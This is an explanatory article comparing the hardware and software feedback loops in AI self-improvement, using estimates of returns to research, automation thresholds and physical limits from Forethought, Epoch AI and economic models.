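# Is the hardware feedback loop in AI more robust than the software loop?

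## The two feedback loops, and what "more robust" can mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system improves when its developers find better ways to build it or give it more computing power. AI can now do some of this work itself, which creates a feedback loop in which better AI helps to produce still better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which yield better AI on the same chips. In the hardware loop, AI leads to more computing power, which yields better AI. Forecasters disagree about which loop is the more dependable source of faster progress, and some think neither is yet strong enough to speed itself up.

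The answer matters for policy. A software loop could run inside one company, on chips it already owns, whereas a hardware loop needs chip designers, factories and raw materials from many countries. Most proposals for governing AI work through hardware, for instance by tracking chips or requiring safety tests above a set amount of computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, warn that rapid software progress would soon make such measures outdated.

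### One turn of each loop

A company can run the software loop on a fixed stock of chips. Its AI systems propose changes to the training method, write the code, run small experiments and keep what works. The company then uses the improved method to train a new model on the same chips, which takes about three months according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Developers can get some gains sooner by tuning a finished model further or giving it better tools. The new model may be more capable, or it may do the same work with less computing power, which lets the company run more copies. In the simplest version, described in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, better algorithms let more "AI researchers" run on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

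The hardware loop has three channels, and a turn looks different in each.

In the chip technology channel, AI does the research and design work that makes each chip better. Firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, now do that work. Once AI finds a better design or process, a fab (a semiconductor factory) adopts it and prints a stock of the new chips. Developers train a stronger model on them, and that model is used to improve the next chip. The number of fabs need not change. Delays vary even within this channel. A fab can often start printing a new chip design straight away, but ASML has to build and install an improved machine before anyone can print with it.

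The chip production channel increases the number of chips. AI and robots build and run the chip factories, and in the full version they also mine and transport the raw materials. More chips lead to more and better AI, which designs better robots. Forethought expects AI to automate this channel last because it needs physical labour as well as thought.

In the capital channel, better AI earns revenue or attracts investment, the developer spends the money on more chips, and those chips yield better AI. AI does not have to help design the chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a path from AI capability to economic output, from output to computing power, and back to capability. Forethought's scheme counts chip technology and chip production as separate loops and does not include a loop for money.

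### Effective compute and capability

Researchers usually compare gains from better algorithms and more chips in terms of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of computing power. A year later it has four times as many chips for training, so it can use 400 units, and its new methods need only a third as much computing power to get the same result. The new run achieves what would have taken 1,200 units with the old methods. The fourfold gain from chips and the threefold gain from algorithms have together raised effective compute twelvefold.

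The invented figures are not far from real ones. Forethought, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress alone cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The multiplication assumes that an algorithmic gain is equally large at every scale. If some gains appear only in very large training runs, software progress depends on hardware growth more than the formula implies.

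Effective compute measures the inputs to a model. Several of the estimates in this debate measure the resulting capabilities with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues find that one extra point is associated with roughly a sixth more training compute, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 15 points.

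### When feedback becomes acceleration

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and most technologies contribute to their own improvement in a similar way. Few accelerate as a result, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. A loop speeds up only if the help from each improvement outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next one.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains the condition with an example. A process has accumulated 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output. It reinvests a tenth of that output, 2 units, so input grows by 1%. Later, accumulated input reaches 400. If output has also doubled, to 40, the process reinvests 4 units and input still grows by 1%. If output has instead risen to 80, it reinvests 8 units and input grows by 2%.

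These cases differ in r, the return to research, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If doubling the input takes output from 20 to 40, r is 1, and if it takes output from 20 to 80, output has doubled twice and r is 2. The table extends the example by one step and adds a case where r is 0.5, with a tenth of output still returning as input.

| Accumulated input | Output and growth, r = 0.5 | Output and growth, r = 1 | Output and growth, r = 2 |
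|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20, 1% | 20, 1% | 20, 1% |
| 400 | 28, 0.7% | 40, 1% | 80, 2% |
| 800 | 40, 0.5% | 80, 1% | 320, 4% |

When r is below 1, the feedback still produces growth, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, even though it adds twice as much. Forethought illustrates this acceleration with the human population, which took about 660 years to grow from 400 million to 800 million and about 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

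For AI, the input is accumulated research effort and the output is the level of the technology. The two connect because a doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Economists usually write the difficulty of research as β (diminishing returns), which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in a field. In the simplest version of a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995,

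$$\dot{A} = \delta L A^{1-\beta}$$

where A is the level of the technology, $\dot{A}$ its rate of improvement, L the amount of research labour and δ a constant. When A doubles, the labour needed to keep A growing at the same percentage rate rises by a factor of $2^{\beta}$. With β at 2 that factor is four. A fully automated loop supplies only twice the labour, so growth slows. With β at 0.5 the factor is about 1.4, the loop still supplies twice the labour, and growth speeds up. The break-even point is β = 1, and in this model r equals 1 divided by β. (Readers who go to the literature should know that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter r for a different exponent. It crosses 1 at the same point, but its values do not match Forethought's.)

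Nobody can observe r directly, so most estimates divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it, which equals r under steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency and research effort each to have roughly tripled every year, which puts r for software at about 1, the break-even value. Both growth rates are uncertain, so the true value could be above or below 1.

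The threshold of 1 also applies only if AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling the technology less than doubles the research effort, so the loop is weaker than r alone indicates.

### Growth that people pay for

The strongest claims about either loop require self-sustaining acceleration, which is growth that speeds up with no increase in inputs from outside the loop. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some version of the software loop already operates, but it would be self-sustaining only if progress accelerated with no growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. The hardware loop needs a different test because it produces computing power. That test holds constant human labour and the money that would have come in without the loop.

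Computing power is already growing very fast without much help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Investors put up most of the money, engineers do most of the chip design, and construction crews do most of the building of fabs and data centres. This growth makes AI better, but it is evidence of a hardware loop only to the extent that AI caused it. One way to identify the part that belongs to the loop is to ask how much of the planned growth in chips would disappear if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

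For chip technology and chip production, it is fairly easy in principle to tell whether the loop is operating, because an AI system either did the design work or did not. It is harder to tell for capital. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as self-evident that the loop already operates within a single firm, where better models bring in money that buys chips. They also note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. A rise in expectations is part of the loop only if it comes from the quality of the latest model rather than from general enthusiasm among investors. And while a single firm can buy more chips at the going price, if every developer has more money and the fabs are full, prices rise and the number of chips stays the same.

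Rapid growth in computing power is therefore weak evidence for a strong hardware loop.

### Senses of "robust"

Forethought describes r as "comfortably" above 1 for chip technology and "robustly" above 1 for chip production, referring to how far r is above 1. If r is 4, an estimate can be badly wrong and still correctly predict that the loop will accelerate. If r is 1.2, a small error is enough to reverse that conclusion, and so is a small decline in r as researchers use up the easy ideas.

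Chip production has the widest claimed margin of the feedback loops but the least direct evidence behind it. Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and that any improvement in robot design would add to that growth. This reasoning is sensible, but there is no record to check it against, because no robot workforce has ever built a fab by itself. The software estimate draws on measured efficiency gains in several fields, though these measurements disagree enough that r could be above or below 1.

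Robustness can also mean resistance to shocks. The hardware supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, and a war, an export ban or a loss of investor confidence could interrupt it. Local opposition is a smaller obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such events would disrupt the software loop less, because chips already installed keep working when a fab closes. However, a decision by one government, or by the few companies that could run the software loop, could disrupt it more easily than the hardware loop.

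A loop can also be more robust because it has more room to continue. Even a loop with a high r can be short-lived if it starts close to a physical limit, because r falls as the limit approaches, and progress stops accelerating and plateaus. Forethought estimates, very roughly, that each loop has several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement left before this happens.

Speed is separate from all of these. r measures whether the next doubling will be quicker than the last, but not how long either takes. Ord calls the time that one full turn of a feedback loop takes its generation time. A loop that takes four years per turn may have an excellent r and still complete only one turn while a loop with a three-month turn completes sixteen. The slower loop may therefore be more robust without being the first to matter.

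### Where the idea came from, and the positions today

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good did not distinguish chips from programs, but the early mathematical versions were hardware loops, as Ord recounts. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, researchers who think twice as fast need one year for the next, then six months, and speed becomes infinite by the end of year four. Hans Moravec later refined the model. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a "compute-centric" model of AI takeoff, which Cunningham and colleagues count among the early formal treatments. One of its premises, as summarized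 in *The AI explosion might never happen*, is that AI will contribute to work such as training algorithms and chip design somewhat before it contributes to the wider economy. In two papers in March 2025, Forethought compared software, chip technology and chip production and examined whether each could accelerate on its own.

Forethought is the main source for the view that the hardware loop is stronger. It estimates that the software loop has about even odds of sustaining acceleration by itself, and that both hardware loops have better odds.

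Others consider the software loop stronger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on software partly because an improved AI system can be put to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed and reach a compatible result, that software progress alone could plausibly accelerate. These views conflict less than the labels suggest, because one side is talking mainly about margin and the other mainly about speed, and Forethought itself expects the software loop to start first. Forethought's hardware estimate even uses data from Davidson's 2023 model, and he co-authored the software report.

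The loops can also help each other, so a hardware loop too weak to accelerate by itself might still make the two accelerate together. Effective compute is the product of hardware and algorithmic efficiency, so doublings from chips and doublings from algorithms add up. Forethought therefore adds the r values. A software loop at 0.8 and a chip technology loop at 0.5 would each fade alone but would accelerate together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which AI fully automates software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity, where modelled growth becomes infinite, within six years.

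Cunningham and colleagues hold that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. They calculate that each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's own engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's Claude models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues add that the effect has been growing, so it may yet reach the threshold. Their calculation covers only the software loop. They set the economic loops aside as slower and did not estimate the strength of a loop through chip research.

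## The case for the hardware loop: higher returns to research and more room to grow

The case for the hardware loop begins with the chip industry's record. For half a century, modest increases in research effort have accompanied enormous improvements in chips. If AI took over that research and the pattern held, each doubling of effort would yield several doublings of chip quality. The case depends mostly on a few of its proponents' numerical estimates.

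### Forethought's estimate for chip technology

Forethought works out r for chip technology in four steps.

The first comes from Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson put recent growth in computing power per dollar at about 25% a year, and growth in real spending on hardware research at about 5%. The ratio of these growth rates is 5, so each doubling of the inputs to hardware research has gone with about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys.

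Those inputs include equipment and materials as well as people, and AI researchers replace only the people. Forethought assumes that human thought makes up 60% of the inputs, which lowers r to 3.

The third step raises r again. If chips become twice as good, a company can run twice as many AI researchers. It can also train a more capable model, so each researcher does better work. Forethought guesses that this second benefit is about as large as the first, which doubles r to about 6.

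Finally, returns fall as researchers use up the easy ideas. Forethought lowers r to about 4 for this reason, and would lower it further because some experts think the current approach to chipmaking is nearing fundamental limits. Even after both adjustments, r stays above 1.

Only the first step rests on data, and the data are thin. Davidson described the numbers in that part of his report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Dividing by a number as small as 5% also magnifies any error in it. If real research spending had grown by 7% a year, r would start at 3.6, and if it had grown by 3%, r would start above 8. The third step is a disputed judgement about how much smarter a model gets with more computing power. But the conclusion does not need that step, because the other three alone give an r of about 2.

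### Robots that build robots

For chip production, Forethought relies on an argument from growth economics instead of a historical ratio. In today's economy, a country can build more machines but cannot manufacture more workers, so extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains. Robots that can do all physical work remove that limit, so twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones. That puts r at 1 even without any improvement in technology.

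Robots still need ore, land and energy, and the supply of these does not double when the number of robots does. The larger these resources' share of what goes into building a robot, the bigger the problem. If that share is a tenth, doubling the robots while the resources stay fixed raises output by a factor of about 1.87 instead of 2, so technology has to improve by about 7% per doubling to make up the difference. Forethought replies that innovation has more than compensated for scarce raw materials in the past. That is a reasonable reading of economic history, but the stock of machines took decades to double then, while a robot economy that doubled every year would need the 7% improvement every year.

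If, say, a tenth of the work of building and running chip factories still needs people, the size of the workforce limits output just as a fixed supply of ore would. The argument is therefore strong for a fully automated economy but weaker for the years before full automation.

### The odds

Forethought turns these estimates into rough probabilities that each loop would accelerate by itself once AI has fully automated the work. It gives software about 50%, chip technology about 65% and chip production about 80%. Software and chip technology together get about 75%, and all three together about 90%. The figures exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles, which Forethought expects to lower the true odds.

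The combined odds are lower than they would be if the loops succeeded or failed independently. In that case, the chance that software or chip technology accelerates on its own would already be about 83%, before counting the help each gives the other. Forethought attributes the lower odds to weak points the loops share. Both hardware loops are weaker if extra computing power does little to make AI more intelligent, and all three loops are weaker if a shortage of experiments or materials keeps extra intelligence from speeding up research much.

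The 65% for chip technology also seems low for an r of 4. The estimate would have to be too high by a factor of four for the loop to fade, and Forethought gives that outcome about one chance in three. Forethought published the work as a rough research note and evidently has much less confidence in the calculation than its phrase "comfortably" above 1 suggests, so the odds are the better guide to what its researchers believe.

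### Room before physical limits

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much effective compute each loop could add before it reaches physical limits.

One measure of chip technology is the number of operations a chip performs per joule of energy. In physics, Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so a joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Assuming about ten erasures per operation, a chip could perform at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, which leaves a little over six orders of magnitude of room for improvement. Most of that room lies beyond the current paradigm of chipmaking, which can improve only about 200-fold, or fewer than eight doublings. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond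 Landauer's limit.

Energy limits how far chip production can grow. At the time of the estimate, AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow about 300,000 times as much computing, or roughly five orders of magnitude more. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

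The software figure, about 13 orders of magnitude, comes from a comparison with the brain. A person's lifetime learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that training a model two generations after GPT-4 would take about 10²⁹, five orders of magnitude more. They add another four to twelve because data and algorithms could be better than a human's, which gives a range of 9 to 17 with a midpoint of 13.

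The table lists these figures with Forethought's other estimates. The last column converts the room for growth into jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, assuming that capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has recently.

| Loop | r | Odds of accelerating alone | Room to grow | Equivalent jumps in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | 12 to 13 orders of magnitude | about 4 |
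| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% | about 6 | about 2 |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | about 5 on Earth, 14 with space | 2 to 5 |

On these figures, software has more room to grow than either hardware channel, and more than both combined if energy comes only from Earth. Including space-based solar power brings hardware's total to about 20 orders of magnitude, which is more than software's. So the claim that hardware has more room to grow depends on a very long view.

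A better argument for the hardware loop is that its ceilings are more certain. They follow from the energy cost of erasing a bit and the amount of sunlight that reaches the Earth. The software ceiling depends on how much better than a brain a learning algorithm could be, which nobody knows. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, the software loop advances quickly but slows after only about three orders of magnitude, and chips and factories drive later progress. In another, software and chip technology together can't accelerate AI progress, but adding chip production makes acceleration possible. Growth then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.

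### How little automation the hardware loop needs

Forethought's values of r describe a world where AI does all the work. For the next few years it matters more how much of the work AI has to do before growth starts to accelerate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues answer that question in their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. In their model, growth becomes explosive, or keeps accelerating, when

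$$f_Y + \frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_A}{(1-\alpha)\,\beta_A} > 1$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $f_Y$ is the share of the work of producing goods and services that AI does.
- $f_S$, $f_H$ and $f_A$ are the shares of research that AI does in software, in hardware and in the rest of the economy.
- $\beta_S$, $\beta_H$ and $\beta_A$ are the values of β (diminishing returns) in those three fields.
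- $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital such as machines and buildings, so $1-\alpha$ is the share that goes to labour.

The left side adds up the further growth in AI labour that results from doubling it. If AI does a fifth of hardware research, doubling AI labour raises total research effort by a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%. With $\beta_H$ at 0.2, that is enough to double the quality of chips. Chips that are twice as good can run twice as much AI labour, so the first doubling leads to exactly one more. If AI does more than a fifth of the research, each round of growth is larger than the last.

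The software term is the counterpart of the hardware term for algorithms. The first term is a form of the capital channel in which the whole economy buys the chips. Research in the rest of the economy contributes through the same channel, because better technology raises output. Better technology also lets the economy accumulate more machines, and dividing by the labour share accounts for that extra gain.

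With $\beta_H$ = 0.2, $\beta_S$ = 1, $\beta_A$ = 3.1 and a labour share of about 0.6, the condition becomes

$$f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1$$

If AI automates only hardware research, $5f_H$ has to exceed 1, so the threshold is 20%. If it automates the same share f of hardware and software research, the sum is 6f and the threshold is 17%. If it automates the same share of everything, the sum is about 7.5f and the threshold is 13%. If it automates only software research, it has to automate all of it just to break even.

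This is the most striking argument for the hardware loop, because it means that AI would only have to do a fifth of what chip designers and process engineers do, rather than replace them. But the result depends heavily on $\beta_H$. Hardware contributes 5 of the 7.5 in the last calculation only because $\beta_H$ is so low, and the thresholds are quite different with higher values.

| What AI automates, in equal shares | β_H = 0.2 | β_H = 0.5 | β_H = 1 |
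|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Hardware and software research | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| All research and production | 13% | 22% | 28% |

At a $\beta_H$ of 1, hardware research loses all its advantage over software research, but the combined loops are less affected. In the simulation that produced a singularity within six years, AI did all the software research and 5% of everything else, which puts the left side of the condition at about 1.33. Raising $\beta_H$ to 1 reduces it to 1.13. That is still above the threshold, but growth would take longer to run away because the margin is smaller.

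The formula also assumes that the tasks AI cannot do never become a serious bottleneck, but in practice they might. A team that gets its circuit layouts instantly may still wait months for a test chip. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result as long as automation keeps spreading to new tasks fast enough. The 20% threshold is therefore relevant if automation keeps rising past it, but is a poor guide to what would happen if automation stopped there.

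Forethought and the NBER paper agree, but they are not independent. Davidson is an author of the paper and the source of Forethought's starting value of 5. Forethought also based its argument about acceleration on mathematical work, then unpublished, by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of Davidson's three co-authors on the NBER paper. An r of 5 and a $\beta_H$ of 0.2 are the same estimate written in two ways, and its credibility depends on whether the history of the chip industry supports it.

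### The record of Moore's law

The value of 0.2 goes back to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results in several industries. One of its examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding.

To measure the effort behind it, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. They divided the total by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers it could hire. On this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives 0.19, so $\beta_H$ is about 0.2.

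Bloom and colleagues present these data as evidence that research productivity fell. The industry needed 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep transistor density growing at the same pace, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Advocates of the hardware loop cite the same data as good news, and both readings are correct. Over those 43 years, transistor density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. A loop that fed this improvement back into research would therefore have had far more than 18 times the effort to draw on.

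The estimate depends on which research counts as work on Moore's law, and Bloom and colleagues tried several measures. Their narrowest measure for the whole industry weights each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. By that measure, research effort grew by 4.8% a year, which implies a $\beta_H$ of 0.14. A broader measure gives 7.6% and 0.22. Counting only Intel gives 13.6% and 0.39, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, and much of the increase in its research came from its growth from a small company into a large one.

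None of these measures reaches 0.5, let alone 1. Anyone defending a value that high has to argue that the history of transistors is a poor guide to the future of AI chips, and there are several ways to do so.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

An AI developer wants performance per dollar, which depends not only on transistor density but also on what each transistor costs, how designers arrange the transistors, how fast the memory is and how well chips communicate with each other. If a denser chip cost proportionally more to make, Moore's law could continue while a developer gained nothing from it. However, Davidson's original calculation used computing power per dollar and also gave 5. This agreement provides some support for the estimate, although both measures describe the same industry and both calculations compare a fast-growing technology with a rough count of the research behind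 it.

A second difficulty is that chip research needs expensive equipment. Bloom and colleagues converted spending into researchers, but part of that money bought machines and materials, so their ratio measures the return on a research budget, not on thinking alone. Forethought's 60% adjustment is meant to correct for this, and it changes the NBER thresholds too. If thought is 60% of the inputs to hardware research, an AI that does all of the thinking automates at most 60% of the research. Meeting a 20% threshold then requires automating a third of the thinking. At a $\beta_H$ of 0.5 the required share is five-sixths, and at 1 the loop cannot accelerate through automated thought alone.

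Advocates can answer that the loop would also pay for equipment, since a more productive economy has more to spend on laboratories. But then the chip technology channel would depend on the capital channel, and the extra spending would not shorten the experiments. Forethought acknowledges that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world, and gives this as one reason to expect AI to automate chip research later than software research.

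The speed of the increase could also matter. The industry's research effort grew by about 7% a year, which gave firms time to train people and divide up the problems. A research force made of AI systems could double within a year. Bloom and colleagues point out that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and that this is more likely when effort doubles suddenly than gradually. The historical ratio is an average over four decades of gradual growth, so it may overstate what a sudden increase in AI labour would achieve at first.

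The most serious doubt concerns physical limits. Bloom and colleagues use data that stop in 2014 and treat Moore's law as perfectly steady until then. They acknowledge that a slowdown would make the fall in research productivity steeper and so raise $\beta_H$. Fewer than eight doublings of energy efficiency remain within the current paradigm, so the next decades may not resemble the past five. Forethought replies that its estimate of 4 already allows for some decline and could fall a long way before it reached 1. It also replies that the limit applies only to the current way of making chips, and that a successor could allow many more doublings before reaching Landauer's limit. The second reply is less secure, because nobody knows how much research it would take to find that successor, and we can't infer it from the record of improving transistors.

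### What AI chips are doing now

Recent data on AI chips suggest that the industry is not yet running out of improvements. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling roughly every 1.7 years. Its quarterly averages cover 24 chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each and adjusted for inflation.

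For comparison, Moore's law works out at about 41% a year, and Davidson's figure for computing power per dollar at about 28%. Progress in AI chips has therefore been faster than both historical trends behind the estimates of r, and the price data show no sign that it is about to stop.

But three years is a short period, and the improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Most of the trend therefore comes from one new generation of chips, and a series ending eighteen months earlier would have suggested stagnation.

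Prices reflect profit margins as well as engineering. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. This is partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while buyers of Nvidia's chips also pay Nvidia's higher margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, performance per dollar would jump without any new research.

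The measure also has a problem that works in the opposite direction. Epoch AI uses each chip's theoretical peak speed, which leaves out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Those improvements matter a great deal when AI systems carry out long tasks with many steps. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that standard, a unit of raw computing power became almost 80% more useful in a year, and the price trend does not include any of that gain.

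Estimating r from this trend also requires knowing how fast research on AI chips has grown, which Epoch AI's figures do not cover. If real research effort grew by 10% a year, r would be about 4, and at 20% it would be a little above 2. It would fall to 1 only if research had grown by 49% a year, as fast as performance per dollar. In his report, Davidson guessed that real investment in hardware research would grow by about 17% a year, continuously compounded, once companies and governments recognised the economic potential of AI. At that rate, the current trend implies an r of about 2.3. This calculation is crude because chips on sale today are based on research from several years ago, when budgets were smaller. But it suggests that the boom may already have brought r well below 5, though not near 1.

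Better chips also account for less than half of the current growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar is improving about 1.5-fold a year, and spending is growing about 1.7-fold, which accounts for the rest. Even doubling the pace of chip research would therefore add less to total growth than its effect on chips alone suggests, unless spending also kept rising.

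The Intel-only measure, the least favourable starting point for chip technology, gives an r of 2.6. Keeping 60% of that for the thinking, counting nothing for more capable models, and applying the same one-third reduction that Forethought makes for harder ideas brings r down to almost exactly 1, the break-even point, before any further cut for physical limits or duplicated work. The chip technology loop therefore reaches break-even only after the least favourable choice at each of these steps, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' central figures already place software at about that point.

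## The case for the software loop: short cycles and no factories

A better chip has to be manufactured before it can improve any AI system. But a company that finds a better algorithm can use it on every chip it already owns, in some cases as soon as engineers install the update.

AI companies are also in a good position to automate this work. They own the code, the experiment logs and the record of what their researchers tried, and they can train models on all of it. To automate chip research, they would need similar records from firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Much software research is also easy to check. For example, an AI system can test many changes to training code and keep those that reduce the compute needed to reach a given result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, developers' own test reports show models generally beating people at optimisation problems, even when the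 people have 8 to 40 hours, but having low success rates on complex debugging.

The AI workforce could be very large. Eth and Davidson point out that training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy, so a company with enough chips to train one can then use them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expect that number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. The copies may work slowly at first. If an AI system needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. But each gain in efficiency reduces that handicap. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software's efficiency now doubles about every six months, and they guess that full automation would cut this to a month or two.

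Whether progress would then keep speeding up depends on r.

### How researchers estimate r for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several kinds of software. They use a fuller version of the Jones model:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of A, the efficiency of the software. I is the research input and θ is a constant. β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new term, λ, measures how much extra progress comes from putting more researchers to work at the same time. It is below 1 when they duplicate each other's work. In this version, r equals λ divided by β. If β is 0.5, r is 2 when there is no duplication (λ = 1), but only 1 when λ is also 0.5.

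One case Erdil and colleagues study is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024, and later versions need less computing power to play as well as earlier ones. The researchers compare this gain in efficiency with the growth in research effort. Progress was mostly gradual, but it jumped in 2020 when the developers introduced a neural network. A simple ratio of growth rates can't distinguish a jump from a steady trend, so the researchers also develop statistical models that allow for random variation and sudden leaps. Their central estimate of r for computer chess is about 0.8, which means a fully automated loop would fade.

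Their estimates for four other fields are higher. These include reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, and linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources. Another is satisfiability solvers, which Forethought calls "problem solvers". These look for a way to meet a long list of logical conditions at once.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
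|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only the interval for satisfiability solvers lies entirely above 1, and those programs have little in common with language models. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field, and they add that a preliminary analysis inside Epoch AI suggested an r at least as high for language models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 for software, drawn from the same research, and includes roughly an order of magnitude of uncertainty in one of the parameters behind that value.

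### Why the estimates straddle 1

The intervals are wide partly because it is unclear whose work to count. A researcher studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the best engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing. Suppose efficiency grows by 40% a year, the narrow count by 50% and the broad count by 20%. Then r is 0.8 using the narrow count and 2 using the broad one, and the data may not show which is right.

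The data may not even show that research effort matters. Erdil and colleagues report that often none of the available measures of research input fits the record significantly better than a model in which research has no effect. The records are probably too short and noisy to show how much research helps, and r can't be estimated without that information.

The available figures also need large corrections to give an r for the whole software loop. Eth and Davidson raise the estimate by up to a factor of two because developers also improve models after training and make them run faster, and these gains multiply those from better training. They raise it by perhaps another factor of two because new methods let models do things that no earlier model could do at any price. This gives an r of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had more and more computing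 power for their experiments, and a software loop on fixed hardware would not.

Forethought reports that Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden made similar corrections in 2025 and arrived at an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The corrections are judgements, and any one of them could move the estimate across the break-even point, so better data on chess or image recognition would not settle the question.

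Software progress would look very different at the two ends of that range. In Eth and Davidson's model, each doubling of software takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for four values of r, assuming the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Next three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 86, 243 and 688 days |
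| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 41, 55 and 74 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 27, 24 and 22 days |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 18, 11 and 7 days |

When r is 1.2, progress accelerates only mildly at first, but if r stayed there, each doubling would come sooner than the last and software would improve without limit after about nine months. In reality, r would fall as the easy ideas ran out.

A loop that fades can still have large effects. At 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly equate this with the improvement leading AI systems now get each year from software, chips and spending combined. A software loop below the threshold could therefore provide about another year of progress at today's speed, starting from systems that could already do AI research on their own.

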